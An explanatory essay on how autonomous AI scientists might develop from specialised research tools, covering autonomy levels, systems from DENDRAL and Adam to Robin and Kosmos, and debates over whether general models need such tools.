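# The path to autonomous AI scientists and the role of intermediate research tools

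## What is an autonomous AI scientist, and what would a staged path to one look like?

An autonomous AI scientist is a computer system that does research from start to finish with little or no human direction. It forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises the hypotheses. Most AI systems used in science do much less. They predict protein shapes, find papers, write code or pick the next sample for a robot to test, and people decide what to do with the output. One common forecast is that these specialised systems, or intermediate research tools, come first, and that more autonomous systems develop from them, partly by using them and partly by learning from what they produce.

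People use the term "AI scientist" loosely. In the 1980s it meant a person who studied AI, and around 2008 it came to mean a machine, according to *What is an AI Scientist?*, a page from FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for biology. Some people now apply it to anything that automates a piece of research, which would include a chatbot with a literature search. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, would limit the term to a system that takes in a general direction of discovery and returns experimental results, an analysis and a paper on a novel finding that could pass peer review in its field. FutureHouse says no system, including its own, has fully met that standard.

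### Four classes of system

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) sorts systems by function into four classes that partly overlap. King has a stake in how the classes are defined because he led the work on Adam, a robot that tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s.

A *scientific assistant* supports one or more research activities, such as literature search or data analysis, under close human direction. An *agentic scientific system* plans and carries out computational research over many steps, and may produce a written report without any physical experiments. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents one example, The AI Scientist, as covering everything from the research idea to the manuscript. A *self-driving laboratory* chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments in a closed loop, within a domain people have set. An *AI scientist*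 combines background knowledge, hypotheses, experiments and interpretation, then revises its hypotheses or theories, "with a specified degree of autonomy".

To illustrate the differences, suppose a laboratory has an enzyme that breaks down a plastic but stops working above 50 °C, and someone wants to know why.

A literature tool finds papers on related enzymes, and a structure predictor such as AlphaFold gives a likely shape for the molecule. Neither result explains the heat problem. The researcher thinks of two possible explanations: a loop near the active site unfolds, or the molecules clump together. She needs an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Clumping should get worse in a more concentrated solution, because the molecules collide more often, while unfolding within a single molecule should hardly depend on concentration. So she plans to heat the enzyme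 at several concentrations and measure how much activity is left.

A coding assistant can turn that plan into commands for a liquid-handling robot, but only if the plan is exact, and many are not. King cites a yeast protocol with the instruction to incubate "overnight", which could mean 12, 16 or 24 hours. The robot fills the plates and an analysis program fits the curves. Suppose activity is low everywhere, even at 30 °C, where the enzyme has always worked. Either both explanations are wrong or the experiment is flawed. The researcher runs a positive control, a different enzyme that reliably works under these conditions, and when that fails too she suspects the reagents. After she replaces them, the losses increase with concentration. This supports clumping over the loop explanation and raises the question of which part of the enzyme's surface is sticky.

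In this story, the tools search, predict, write code, pipette and fit curves, while the person picks the question, invents the explanations, finds the test that distinguishes them, works out why the first run failed and changes her mind. An AI scientist would have to do the person's work as well. An agentic scientific system might handle the reading, planning and coding, and analyse someone else's measurements. A self-driving laboratory could vary temperature, acidity and concentration until it found the recipe with the highest activity, possibly without any model of clumping. For King, any break in the loop makes a system a tool, a strict rule that excludes many systems whose makers call them scientists.

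### Levels of autonomy

King also grades autonomy from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. The examples for levels 1 to 3 are systems he describes, classified using his definitions, and the examples for levels 4 and 5 are hypothetical.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs calculations or searches on request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | A statistics program that fits a line to data |
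| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded scientific task | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result | AlphaFold, predicting a protein's structure |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly | Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that generate and rank biomedical hypotheses |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model, within a preset question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits | Eve, a robot that chose which compounds to screen as possible drugs |
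| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms its own sub-questions and runs a programme in a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | A system with the brief "find out why yeast cells age" |
| 5: Open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process | A system that picks a neglected problem and designs a new instrument to study it |

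In August 2026 King judged that no existing system matched the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

Class and level measure different things. Adam counts as an AI scientist because it reasoned about explicit hypotheses, and Eve as a self-driving laboratory because it mostly searched for good compounds. Yet both are at about level 3, because people had fixed the question and the set of experiments each worked with. The same software can also operate at different levels. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a system that drafts tasks, generates ideas, plans, runs experiments in an isolated computing environment, builds comparison cases, analyses the results and writes the report. Researchers used a development version as a partner on a paper accepted at ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference. They also ran the system without a human partner on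 open problems in machine learning.

King wants autonomy reported separately from capability (how well a system performs), generality (how many domains it works in), reliability (how often and how badly it errs), scale, significance and risk. In his examples, AlphaFold is extremely capable but has almost no autonomy, since people give it the problem and interpret the answer. Adam had a good deal of autonomy but very little generality, since it could choose only among one family of yeast-growth experiments. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, ran its own syntheses and reported dozens of new compounds, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them. A single score would hide these differences, and it would penalise a laboratory for closely supervising a very capable system because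 the chemistry is dangerous.

The gap between what a system can propose and what people can trust may matter more than the system's autonomy or ability. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap from a network of researchers in the field, treats this gap as the main limit on autonomous science.

The label given to a system is weak evidence of its autonomy. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places two chemistry agents, Coscientist and ChemCrow, among systems capable of "full agentic discovery", while King treats both as agentic systems with only bounded powers of revision. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) classes The AI Scientist as human-verified execution because a person still has to decide whether the science holds. Ding and colleagues classified 24 runnable systems and found nine that closed the research loop. In seven of the nine, the loop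 was a mechanical re-run, and in another the only evidence of success was the developers' own account. The only one with outside validation predates language-model agents. King proposes assigning levels from a log of what people did during the project, weighted by importance, so that changing a reagent bottle counts for little and supplying the decisive idea counts for a lot.

### The parts of a research agent

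Nearly all recent systems of this kind are built around a *language model*, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text that generates text, including computer code, piece by piece. A *research agent* is a language model that plans and takes many steps with software tools toward a research goal. It works in a loop. The model receives the goal and the current state and proposes an action, such as running a script. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent by this loop, because the loop lets a system try another approach when one fails. For research, Ding and colleagues also require that the system, not a person, select the next action within at least one stage of the work.

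The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists a scaffold's main parts as the fixed instructions that precede every call to the model, the code that passes the model's requests to the right tool, and the code that extracts a final answer. Developers can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon without retraining the model, so two agents with the same model can perform quite differently. Ha's experiments in removing parts of his system suggest that reliable autonomy depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

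An agent's *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of its reasoning, actions and results. In the enzyme project, the trajectory would include the failed first run and the control that exposed the bad reagents, both of which a published paper would probably leave out.

A *verifier* is anything that checks whether an output is right. In mathematics it can be a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. For software it can be a set of tests, and for chemistry a measurement. A language model's assessment of its own work is a poor substitute. According to Ding and colleagues, ChemCrow's developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it acted as judge. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that checking a candidate costs almost nothing in mathematics and program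 search, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

That difference matters because of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by scoring its attempts and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. When a verifier does the scoring, developers can run this training at great scale. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* credits it with much of current agents' skill at planning and using tools. King doubts that it fits science as a whole. Reinforcement learning works best when actions use few resources, feedback is quick and a single number can measure success, but an experiment may take months, use up scarce material and give an ambiguous result. He thinks active learning, in which a system picks the experiments that will most improve its model of the world, is a closer match. Reinforcement learning may still suit the computational parts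 of research better than the laboratory parts.

### Three claims inside the forecast

Accounts of progress toward AI scientists often describe a series of steps. Wei and colleagues begin with AI as a "computational oracle", an expert tool that answers one kind of question. Next comes an automated assistant that completes set stages of a project, then an autonomous partner that runs the whole research cycle, and finally a prospective "generative architect" that invents instruments and theoretical frameworks. King likewise expects machines to take over well-defined parts of research first, while people choose the questions and keep overall control, and later to take over some of those roles too. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, describe a similar progression but expect people to stay central to framing problems and judging results, so these steps need not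 lead to level 5.

Sorting AI systems into levels of autonomy gives no reason to think that anyone needs the lower levels to reach the higher ones. The forecast of a staged path combines at least three claims, and each could be true while another is false.

The *order claim* is that specialised tools arrive before end-to-end agents, meaning agents that cover a whole project from choosing an approach to reporting a tested result. Dates can settle this if the comparison is fair. Adam closed its loop more than a decade before AlphaFold 2 appeared, but only in a narrow area of yeast genetics, so it is a weak counterexample to a claim about broad systems. A strong counterexample would be an agent that completed whole projects in a field with no useful specialised tools. The claim would be empty if we called whatever came first a tool.

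The *dependence claim* is that later systems need the earlier ones. In its strong form, nobody could build the later systems without the earlier ones; in a weaker form, they could, but later or at greater cost. Strong dependence implies that the earlier systems come first, but that order isn't enough to establish dependence, because things often precede one another without helping. To judge the claim, we need to know how an earlier system would help build a later one. It could do so in three ways: by becoming a component, by supplying training data, or by doing some of the work.

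An earlier system serves as a *component* when the later one calls it while working. FutureHouse describes research automation this way, in four layers. A human sets a quest, and an AI scientist pursues it. The AI scientist uses assistant agents for jobs such as literature search or protein design, and those agents use laboratory experiments and predictive models like AlphaFold. To test whether a field needs these components, researchers could give an agent only a general model, a web browser and somewhere to run code. If it did equally well on the same projects, or wrote its own replacement tools whenever it needed them, the component route would be unnecessary in that field.

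The *data claim*, which concerns the second route, is that the output of earlier systems trains later ones. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. In *expert iteration*, a model makes many attempts, a verifier keeps the good ones, and developers train the model on those. The claim can hold even if strong dependence fails, since the data might help without being essential. How much the data helps depends largely on what it contains. AlphaFold's database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which is very useful for training a model to predict structures, but it contains no examples of anyone choosing an experiment or recovering from a bad one. Trajectories do contain such examples, and so could the logs of automated laboratories, which can keep the failures and null results that journals tend to leave out. Two findings would count against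 the data claim: that models trained on this material did no better at research than otherwise similar models in a controlled comparison, or that developers had built capable research agents using only human-written text and freshly generated practice problems.

As *labour*, earlier systems help people build the later one by writing its code, running its training experiments or testing it. The later system doesn't have to call the earlier ones or train on their output. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released model for mathematics and search, includes its contributors' ratings of how far AI could act alone in each part of their development work. On a five-level scale, the ratings ran from 2, where AI follows procedures that people specify, to 4, where it plans and executes within objectives that people set. AI had more autonomy in operational tasks than in design. The labour route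 would fail if companies that relied heavily on AI produced successors no sooner, and no better, than they would have without it. That could happen even where autonomy ratings are high, because the ratings don't measure productivity.

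## In what order have research tools and research agents appeared?

The claim about order is the easiest of the three to check because the systems can be dated. They did not appear in a single sequence from tools to scientists, mainly because of Adam.

### Programs for single steps

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in medicine, led the DENDRAL project at Stanford in the 1960s and 1970s. DENDRAL worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. Many structures can share one chemical formula, so the program searched the possible structures and used chemists' rules to discard unlikely ones. It reached expert level in this one speciality, and King calls it the first expert system. Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, learned rules for interpreting spectra from examples.

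Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues developed BACON, a program that looked for equations in tables of numbers using rules of thumb. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. It stopped when a result stayed constant. These rules can lead to Kepler's third law, starting from each planet's distance from the Sun, D, in units of the Earth's distance, and its orbital period, P, in years. D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P, which falls from 1.61 for Mercury to 0.44 for Jupiter. D rises while D/P falls, so it tries their product, D²/P, which rises from 0.62 to 2.28. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is 1.00 for both planets. This constant ratio is Kepler's third law, though a person had to decide that distance and period were the columns worth comparing.

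In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that some published papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold. No paper connected fish oil with Raynaud's, so Swanson proposed the connection as a hypothesis. He did much of the linking himself, but the method was simple enough for others to program later.

All of this work used data that people had already collected. According to King, the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly came in 1990, from Jan Żytkow, one of BACON's developers, and his colleagues. Such a system could collect the data it needed.

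### How Adam closed the loop

Adam, which King's team described in papers in 2004 and 2009, did this for gene function in baker's yeast. Biochemists knew that certain reactions must happen in yeast and that enzymes must catalyze them, but not which genes code for those enzymes. Adam was meant to find those genes.

The program started with a model of yeast metabolism, written in formal logic as statements about which enzymes turn one compound into another. A hypothesis was another statement in the same language, such as "gene A codes for this enzyme", so the program could deduce its predictions. If gene A codes for the enzyme, then yeast without gene A should grow poorly unless someone feeds it the compound the enzyme normally makes.

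Next it had to choose an experiment. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose there are three candidate genes, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that deleting a gene causes the telltale poor growth 90% of the time if it is the right gene and 10% if it isn't. An experiment is more useful the more its result depends on which hypothesis is true. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Deleting gene A would yield 0.53 bits on average and deleting gene C only 0.36, so deleting gene A is the better first experiment.

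The robotics then grew the chosen strains under the chosen conditions and measured their growth, and Adam updated its probabilities. In the example, it multiplies each gene's probability by the chance of the observed result if that gene were the right one, then rescales the products to total 1. If the yeast without gene A grows poorly, the products are 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02, and the new probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If the yeast grows normally, the new probabilities are 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36, and gene B is the obvious one to test next. Adam then repeated the cycle.

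King describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own through such cycles. *AutoResearch AI* ranks it lower, among early systems that automated selected parts of discovery in structured settings. The two accounts differ mainly in how they count the work people had done beforehand. Adam's cycle was complete, but it depended on a metabolic model that biologists had already built.

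Adam also had predecessors. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, by Adam's builders, lists the technologies that a robot scientist combines, including computer-controlled instruments, robotics to link them and a computational model of the thing under study. King had applied logic-based learning to drug design as early as 1992. So Adam shows that a closed loop can be built before *general* research tools exist, but not that it can be built without any tools.

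Eve followed in 2015 and applied the same approach to early drug discovery. It tested some compounds, used the results to predict which others were likely to work, and tested those next. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories.

### AlphaFold and the first chemistry agents

AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, predicts the shapes of a huge range of proteins from their amino-acid sequences, often to atomic accuracy. AlphaFold 3 added their interactions with DNA, small molecules and ions in 2024. Biologists can use the predictions in almost any project that involves a protein. Like Adam, AlphaFold depended on earlier tools. King credits the statistical biology of the 1990s and 2000s with the databases and sequence-comparison methods that made AlphaFold possible.

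The first chemistry agents built on language models appeared in 2023. ChemCrow connected a model to specialist chemistry software. In *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, White, who helped build ChemCrow, told Duoto that access to calculators and chemistry programs made the model's answers much better. Coscientist could search the web and equipment manuals, write and run code, and send commands to laboratory hardware. A chemist could describe a goal in ordinary English, whereas Adam's builders first had to translate a whole field into logic. The new agents were weaker at revising their ideas, since they mostly carried out and checked plans. King warns that a bad plan could damage equipment.

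The table draws mainly on King's history.

| System | Date | Domain | What the system did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL and Meta-DENDRAL | 1960s–1970s | Molecular structure from mass spectra | Interpreted data; learned rules | Supplied chemical knowledge and spectra |
| BACON | 1970s–1980s | Small tables of numbers | Found equations | Chose the variables, took the measurements |
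| Swanson's method | 1986 | Published medical research | Suggested links between literatures | Judged and tested the links |
| Adam | 2004–2009 | Gene function in yeast | Formed hypotheses, chose and ran experiments, updated | Built the metabolic model, set the question and the methods |
| Eve | 2015 | Early drug screening | Chose and ran tests, updated | Designed the tests, set the targets |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | Protein structure | Predicted shapes | Everything before and after the prediction |
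| ChemCrow | 2023 | Chemistry tasks stated in English | Planned tasks and called chemistry software | Set the tasks, judged the answers |
| Coscientist | 2023 | Chemistry tasks stated in English | Planned, coded and ran reactions | Set the goals, supplied the equipment |

The table's columns show two separate trends. Systems came to cover wider domains, from a single kind of spectrum to most proteins and then to any chemistry task a person can describe. They also came to automate more of the research cycle, from a single step to the whole cycle. Adam automated much of the cycle in a very narrow domain, while AlphaFold covered a wide domain but automated little of the cycle. The claim that tools came first and scientists later treats the two trends as one, and it fails as a general rule because of Adam.

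The narrower claim that broad tools come before broad agents is only slightly better supported. White and his colleagues had PaperQA, a tool that answers questions from scientific papers, by January 2023, and the agent ChemCrow followed in April. But in January PaperQA was only about half as good as people, by White's account, and bringing it close to their level took about a year. ChemCrow therefore appeared before PaperQA had matured. The AI Scientist, an agent that takes machine learning research from idea to manuscript, came out in August 2024, a month before the paper on PaperQA's much stronger successor. Because the gaps are short and the order is sometimes reversed, we can't infer much from dates alone about whether the agents needed the tools.

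### FutureHouse's planned sequence

FutureHouse is more informative, because its founders deliberately followed something like the staged path and documented which parts they reused. In *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) set a ten-year goal of building semi-autonomous AI for research. The organisation kept a "Challenge Book" of tasks to measure progress. An easy task was to design the short pieces of DNA needed to copy a gene for a fluorescent protein, and a harder one was to explain why one cell doesn't group with the others in a dataset. No AI system at the time could do even the simplest tasks. Rodriques expected that to change soon because of ChemCrow, so the plan to build tools began partly from the success of an agent.

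Much of the early work was routine engineering. PaperQA almost doubled its score after the team improved how it read files and found open-access papers, without a breakthrough in the underlying method. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes its successor, PaperQA2, which works in many steps, whereas a simpler system would retrieve once and answer. A language model turns a question into a keyword search, and the software splits the papers it finds into passages. It then ranks summaries of the relevant passages and keeps the best ones for later steps.

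To test it, the team wrote 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers were in the literature. By March 2025, according to White, FutureHouse's latest models scored 90% on this kind of test, compared with 67% for biologists with PhD-level training. He added that the questions were more like trivia than real science.

White, Rodriques and colleagues released four specialised agents on 1 May 2025 (*FutureHouse Platform*, 2025). Crow gave short answers from the literature, Falcon wrote long reviews, and Owl answered the question "Has anyone done X before?" Phoenix, a renamed ChemCrow, planned chemistry experiments. FutureHouse also had Finch, which analysed data by writing and running code. Rodriques said in MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* that the separate agents would "all be engineered to work together seamlessly".

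Less than three weeks after the platform's launch, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) announced a system that combined Crow, Falcon and Finch. A small team had gone from the idea to a submitted paper in two and a half months. Having the three components ready probably helped, though there is no team that worked without them to compare against.

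Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Given only the name of the disease, Robin drew on 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms behind it, then ranked them using a language model that compared them in pairs. The top-ranked idea was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin then went through about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked those too. The researchers tested the top five, using fluorescent beads because they were easier to get than the debris Robin had suggested. Finch analysed the measurements and found that one drug, Y-27632, made the cells clear more beads. A second round of ten drugs produced a stronger candidate, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

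Finch calculated that ripasudil increased clearing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75-fold. Both analyses found an increase, but the estimates differed by a factor of about four, which matters to anyone deciding whether to develop a drug. The discovery was also closer to Swanson's method than the announcement might suggest, since one of the papers Robin had read already reported that Y-27632 improves clearing in sluggish cells of this kind.

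By the time *Nature* published the work in May 2026, the team had added tests in primary human cells and a second proposed mechanism, but had narrowed its claims. The preprint presented Robin as automating the key intellectual steps of science and as having found a novel treatment. The published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), claims that Robin automates hypothesis generation and data analysis, and describes "promising therapeutic candidates". Nature Asia reports that the candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

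Robin is an example of an earlier tool becoming a component, since its Crow and Falcon agents both run on PaperQA2. Its Finch agent came from the team's earlier work on testing data-analysis agents. These specialised tools found and analysed the evidence, but general-purpose models came up with most of the ideas. OpenAI's o4-mini generated the hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as the judge, using a prompt based on experts' preferences.

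Robin was also less of an agent than its components, because it ran a fixed sequence of steps. Ghareeb and colleagues rewrote it that way after noticing that it almost always called its tools in the same order. People still carried out the experiments, and domain experts had to write careful instructions for Finch.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) followed in November 2025 from Edison Scientific, where White and Rodriques also supervise the research. It again combined a literature agent from the PaperQA2 line with a data-analysis agent from the Finch line. The main addition was a structured "world model", a shared record of what the agents have found so far. In each cycle, Kosmos launches up to ten tasks, adds summaries of the results to the record, and uses the record to decide what to do next. In an average run, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code, nearly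 ten times as many as Robin.

Kosmos covers more fields than Robin but completes less of the research loop, even though it came later in the same organisation's planned sequence. Its seven reported discoveries come from fields as different as solar-cell materials and the genetics of diabetes. Robin proposed experiments and revised its ideas once people had done them, whereas Kosmos runs no new experiments. Kosmos starts with a dataset that people have collected and cleaned, and it can't fetch public data to check a result.

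To check Kosmos, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to verify them without seeing its code or citations. The scientists supported 79.4% of the statements overall, including 85.5% of those from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. The team also compared Kosmos's findings with work it hadn't seen. In one comparison, on how cooling protects mouse brains, nine of Kosmos's top fifteen chemical changes were also in the top fifteen of a human team's analysis of the same data.

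Four of the seven discoveries were new, and these are harder to check. In the most ambitious one, Kosmos proposed that certain neurons lose a set of protective proteins with age, which exposes a molecular signal that prompts immune cells to eat the neurons. The researchers found a weaker version of this pattern in another group's mouse data, and the same pattern in data from people with Alzheimer's disease. They did part of this checking with Kosmos's own data-analysis agent, so it was not fully independent. All the evidence was correlational, and it would take an experiment to find out whether losing the proteins causes the damage.

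FutureHouse's sequence shows that earlier tools can quickly become working parts of later systems. It provides little evidence about whether the later systems needed those tools, because nobody has reported testing a version of Robin or Kosmos with an ordinary web search in place of the literature agent. People also remain involved in the research, and FutureHouse now describes its flagship programme as a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with AI tools.

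### Are the phases in surveys evidence?

Several surveys divide this history into phases, which can make a staged path look like an established fact. The most explicit, *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025), identifies a phase of foundational modules in 2022–2023, one of closed-loop integration in 2024, and one of scaling, impact and collaboration from 2025.

Their examples don't fit these dates very well. Coscientist is in the first phase, yet they credit it with closed-loop chemical synthesis, which sounds like the second. LitLLM, a literature-review tool of the kind one would expect in the first phase, is in the second. One quantum-computing system appears in both, although their table dates it to December 2024. Starting in 2022 also leaves out Adam. They mention older symbolic programs but say these could not interface with real experiments, although Adam could.

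*Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) gives a different sequence, from retrieval to citation linking, summarisation and then end-to-end agents. The sequence holds partly because the survey's main comparison covers only systems that write or revise manuscripts, and excludes those whose main output is an experimental result. That limit is sensible for a survey of academic writing, but it leaves out the robot laboratories that would interrupt the sequence. Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues also say only that the history "can be read as" a progression, and they organise the survey by task, output and method of checking.

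The order depends as much on how we categorize systems as on which ones we choose. *AutoResearch AI* can describe progress as gradual partly because it counts Adam as automating components. If we follow King and count it as automating a complete loop, one of the oldest systems is also one of the most autonomous. Wei and colleagues describe their levels as an "evolution", but they define the levels by what a system can do, so a new system can belong to an old level. For example, AlphaFold 3 is an expert tool in their sense, but it came out a year after ChemCrow, which they place among the agents. *Beyond Tool Use*, an abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, claims less, presenting its three stages, from predictive networks to scientific agents, as a "conceptual framework".

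The phases are therefore classifications that people made afterwards, so the number of surveys that include them adds no support for the staged path. The surveys do contain some useful evidence. Tie and colleagues mapped more than 50 systems onto six stages of research and found that most do well at only two or three, which fits the view that partial systems are easier to build than complete ones. A proper test of the order claim would fix the criteria first, score every system since DENDRAL separately for breadth and for completeness of the loop, and only then look at the dates.

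## Must specialised tools come first, or can general models skip them?

Specialised tools often came before research agents, but that order alone doesn't show that the agents needed them. A sceptic could say that a good enough general model would have managed without them. It helps to ask why specialised systems should be easier to build, and then to look at mathematics, where developers have built both specialised and general systems.

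### Why tools might have to come first

Developers can check a bounded task more easily than a whole research project. They can test a structure predictor by comparing its output with structures that laboratories have already measured. If a system instead explains why an enzyme fails in the heat, someone has to run more experiments to test the explanation and decide whether the original ones had the right controls. Systems are easier to improve when developers can measure their performance, so bounded systems tend to improve first.

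Tools that handle only one part of research are also useful before anyone can automate the other parts. A biologist will use a good literature search even if she does everything else herself. But a system that gets nineteen steps of a project right and the twentieth wrong may be worse than having no system if nobody spots the mistake.

Errors also compound over a long project. If a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each independently has a 95% chance of success, the whole project has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the chance is 82%.

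| Reliability of each step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A person who uses a 95%-reliable tool for one step can often correct the one failure in 20, but an agent that strings 20 such steps together fails almost two times in three. *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (2026), an essay by a developer of chemistry simulation software, argues similarly that an agent can't screen a set of compounds, simulate the best ones and propose 20 new ones unless it can do each of these tasks routinely.

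The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody repairs a mistake, but neither assumption holds for agents. If an agent detects 80% of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with a 95% chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.988, and all 20 succeed 79% of the time. Detecting four out of five failures and retrying them once therefore helps almost as much as raising the basic reliability of each step from 95% to 99%. An agent that detected every failure and retried each one once would finish 95% of its projects.

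Failures can also share a cause. If an agent misunderstands the question, it may get many steps wrong in the same project, which one wrong step would have ruined anyway. For the same average reliability, other projects then contain fewer failures, so more projects succeed than the simple calculation predicts. The 36% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent. Much also depends on whether the agent can notice its mistakes. It can easily tell that a program has crashed, but it may well miss a plausible number that is four times too large.

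All this gives good reasons to expect tools early, but it doesn't show that agents need them.

### Many services or one agent?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, described in detail how automation could proceed through many separate systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He calls these systems services because each performs a task that someone wants done, within limits on time and resources. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference series, he described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate", most of them fairly narrow. The services can include agents, but in a passage quoted on the EA Forum, Drexler denies that agents are "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

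Drexler gives an example in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. To train a neural network, a program has to know how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect its errors. Researchers once derived the formulas for this by hand for each family of networks, which was slow and error-prone. Theano and later software derived them automatically, which let many more people work on neural networks. Theano was not a scientist, but it sped up the research that led to today's models. Drexler also points to tools that choose a network's training settings, which often need only a tenth as much computation as a simple search through combinations of settings.

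In Drexler's account, someone or something must decide which tool to use next. He argues that coordinating tools "is itself a task", so another service can do it, and he thinks general language models already make good interfaces to tools. But a language model that picks a tool, reads the result and picks again is a research agent. His account is therefore close to the staged path, in which narrow tools arrive first and a coordinator uses them as components. He rejects the idea that progress needs one self-contained system that improves itself.

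Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI tools will become agents. The essay answers a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to a person. Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps less as the rest takes up more of the total time. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, eight for coding and analysis and two for a person to decide what to do next. Even if tools cut the eight days to nothing, the person's two days would limit the speedup to five times.

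People may also stop adding much to the work they do with AI. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, from around 2007 more and more victories came from exploiting mistakes by the opposing team's human player, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Gwern also expects agents to be better at pure reasoning, because they can choose which data to collect and how long to think about it. Adam, the yeast robot, had this advantage when it chose which gene to delete next. Gwern argues that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, so it should do at least as well as the tool everywhere, and better wherever acting helps. Gwern acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act.

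Robin is a small counterexample, since it worked well enough as a fixed sequence of steps. Letting a system choose its own steps helps only when the best next step varies. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could also slow adoption.

Gwern's argument is compatible with the order claim because the pressure, even where it is strong, acts on tools that people have already built. The argument also describes one way the staged path could happen, with developers giving existing tools more and more freedom to act. It doesn't count against dependence either, because the essay lists the use of outside software and databases among the things that make agents better.

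### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, poses a more serious challenge in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computation end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers usually work as if their computation were fixed, in which case adding what they know about a subject is one of the few ways to improve. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and simpler systems that search or learn on a larger scale overtake the knowledge-based ones, which stop improving.

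Sutton draws examples from several fields. In chess, many researchers tried to program in human understanding, but the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced programs designed to look for edges and simple shapes.

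Liu (2026), in *The Second Half of AI for Science*, applies the lesson to research agents. A friend's team had tried elaborate pipelines, hand-built rules and careful prompts to get better hypotheses for protein design. When new versions of GPT and Claude arrived, the hypotheses improved significantly with hardly any of these additions. This is one anecdote without measurements, but it illustrates how a better model could make part of a scaffold obsolete. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion from simulated business tasks. Coding agents still failed to generalise to complex workflows, so specialised tools and safeguards will matter in the near term, according to the paper. But each of those fixes addresses one kind of failure, and the paper predicts that general methods will eventually outperform them.

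In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton says that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", which is a reason to expect hand-built systems to come first. But his argument also implies that the later general system won't need what the hand-built system contained, which challenges the claim that general models depend on specialised tools.

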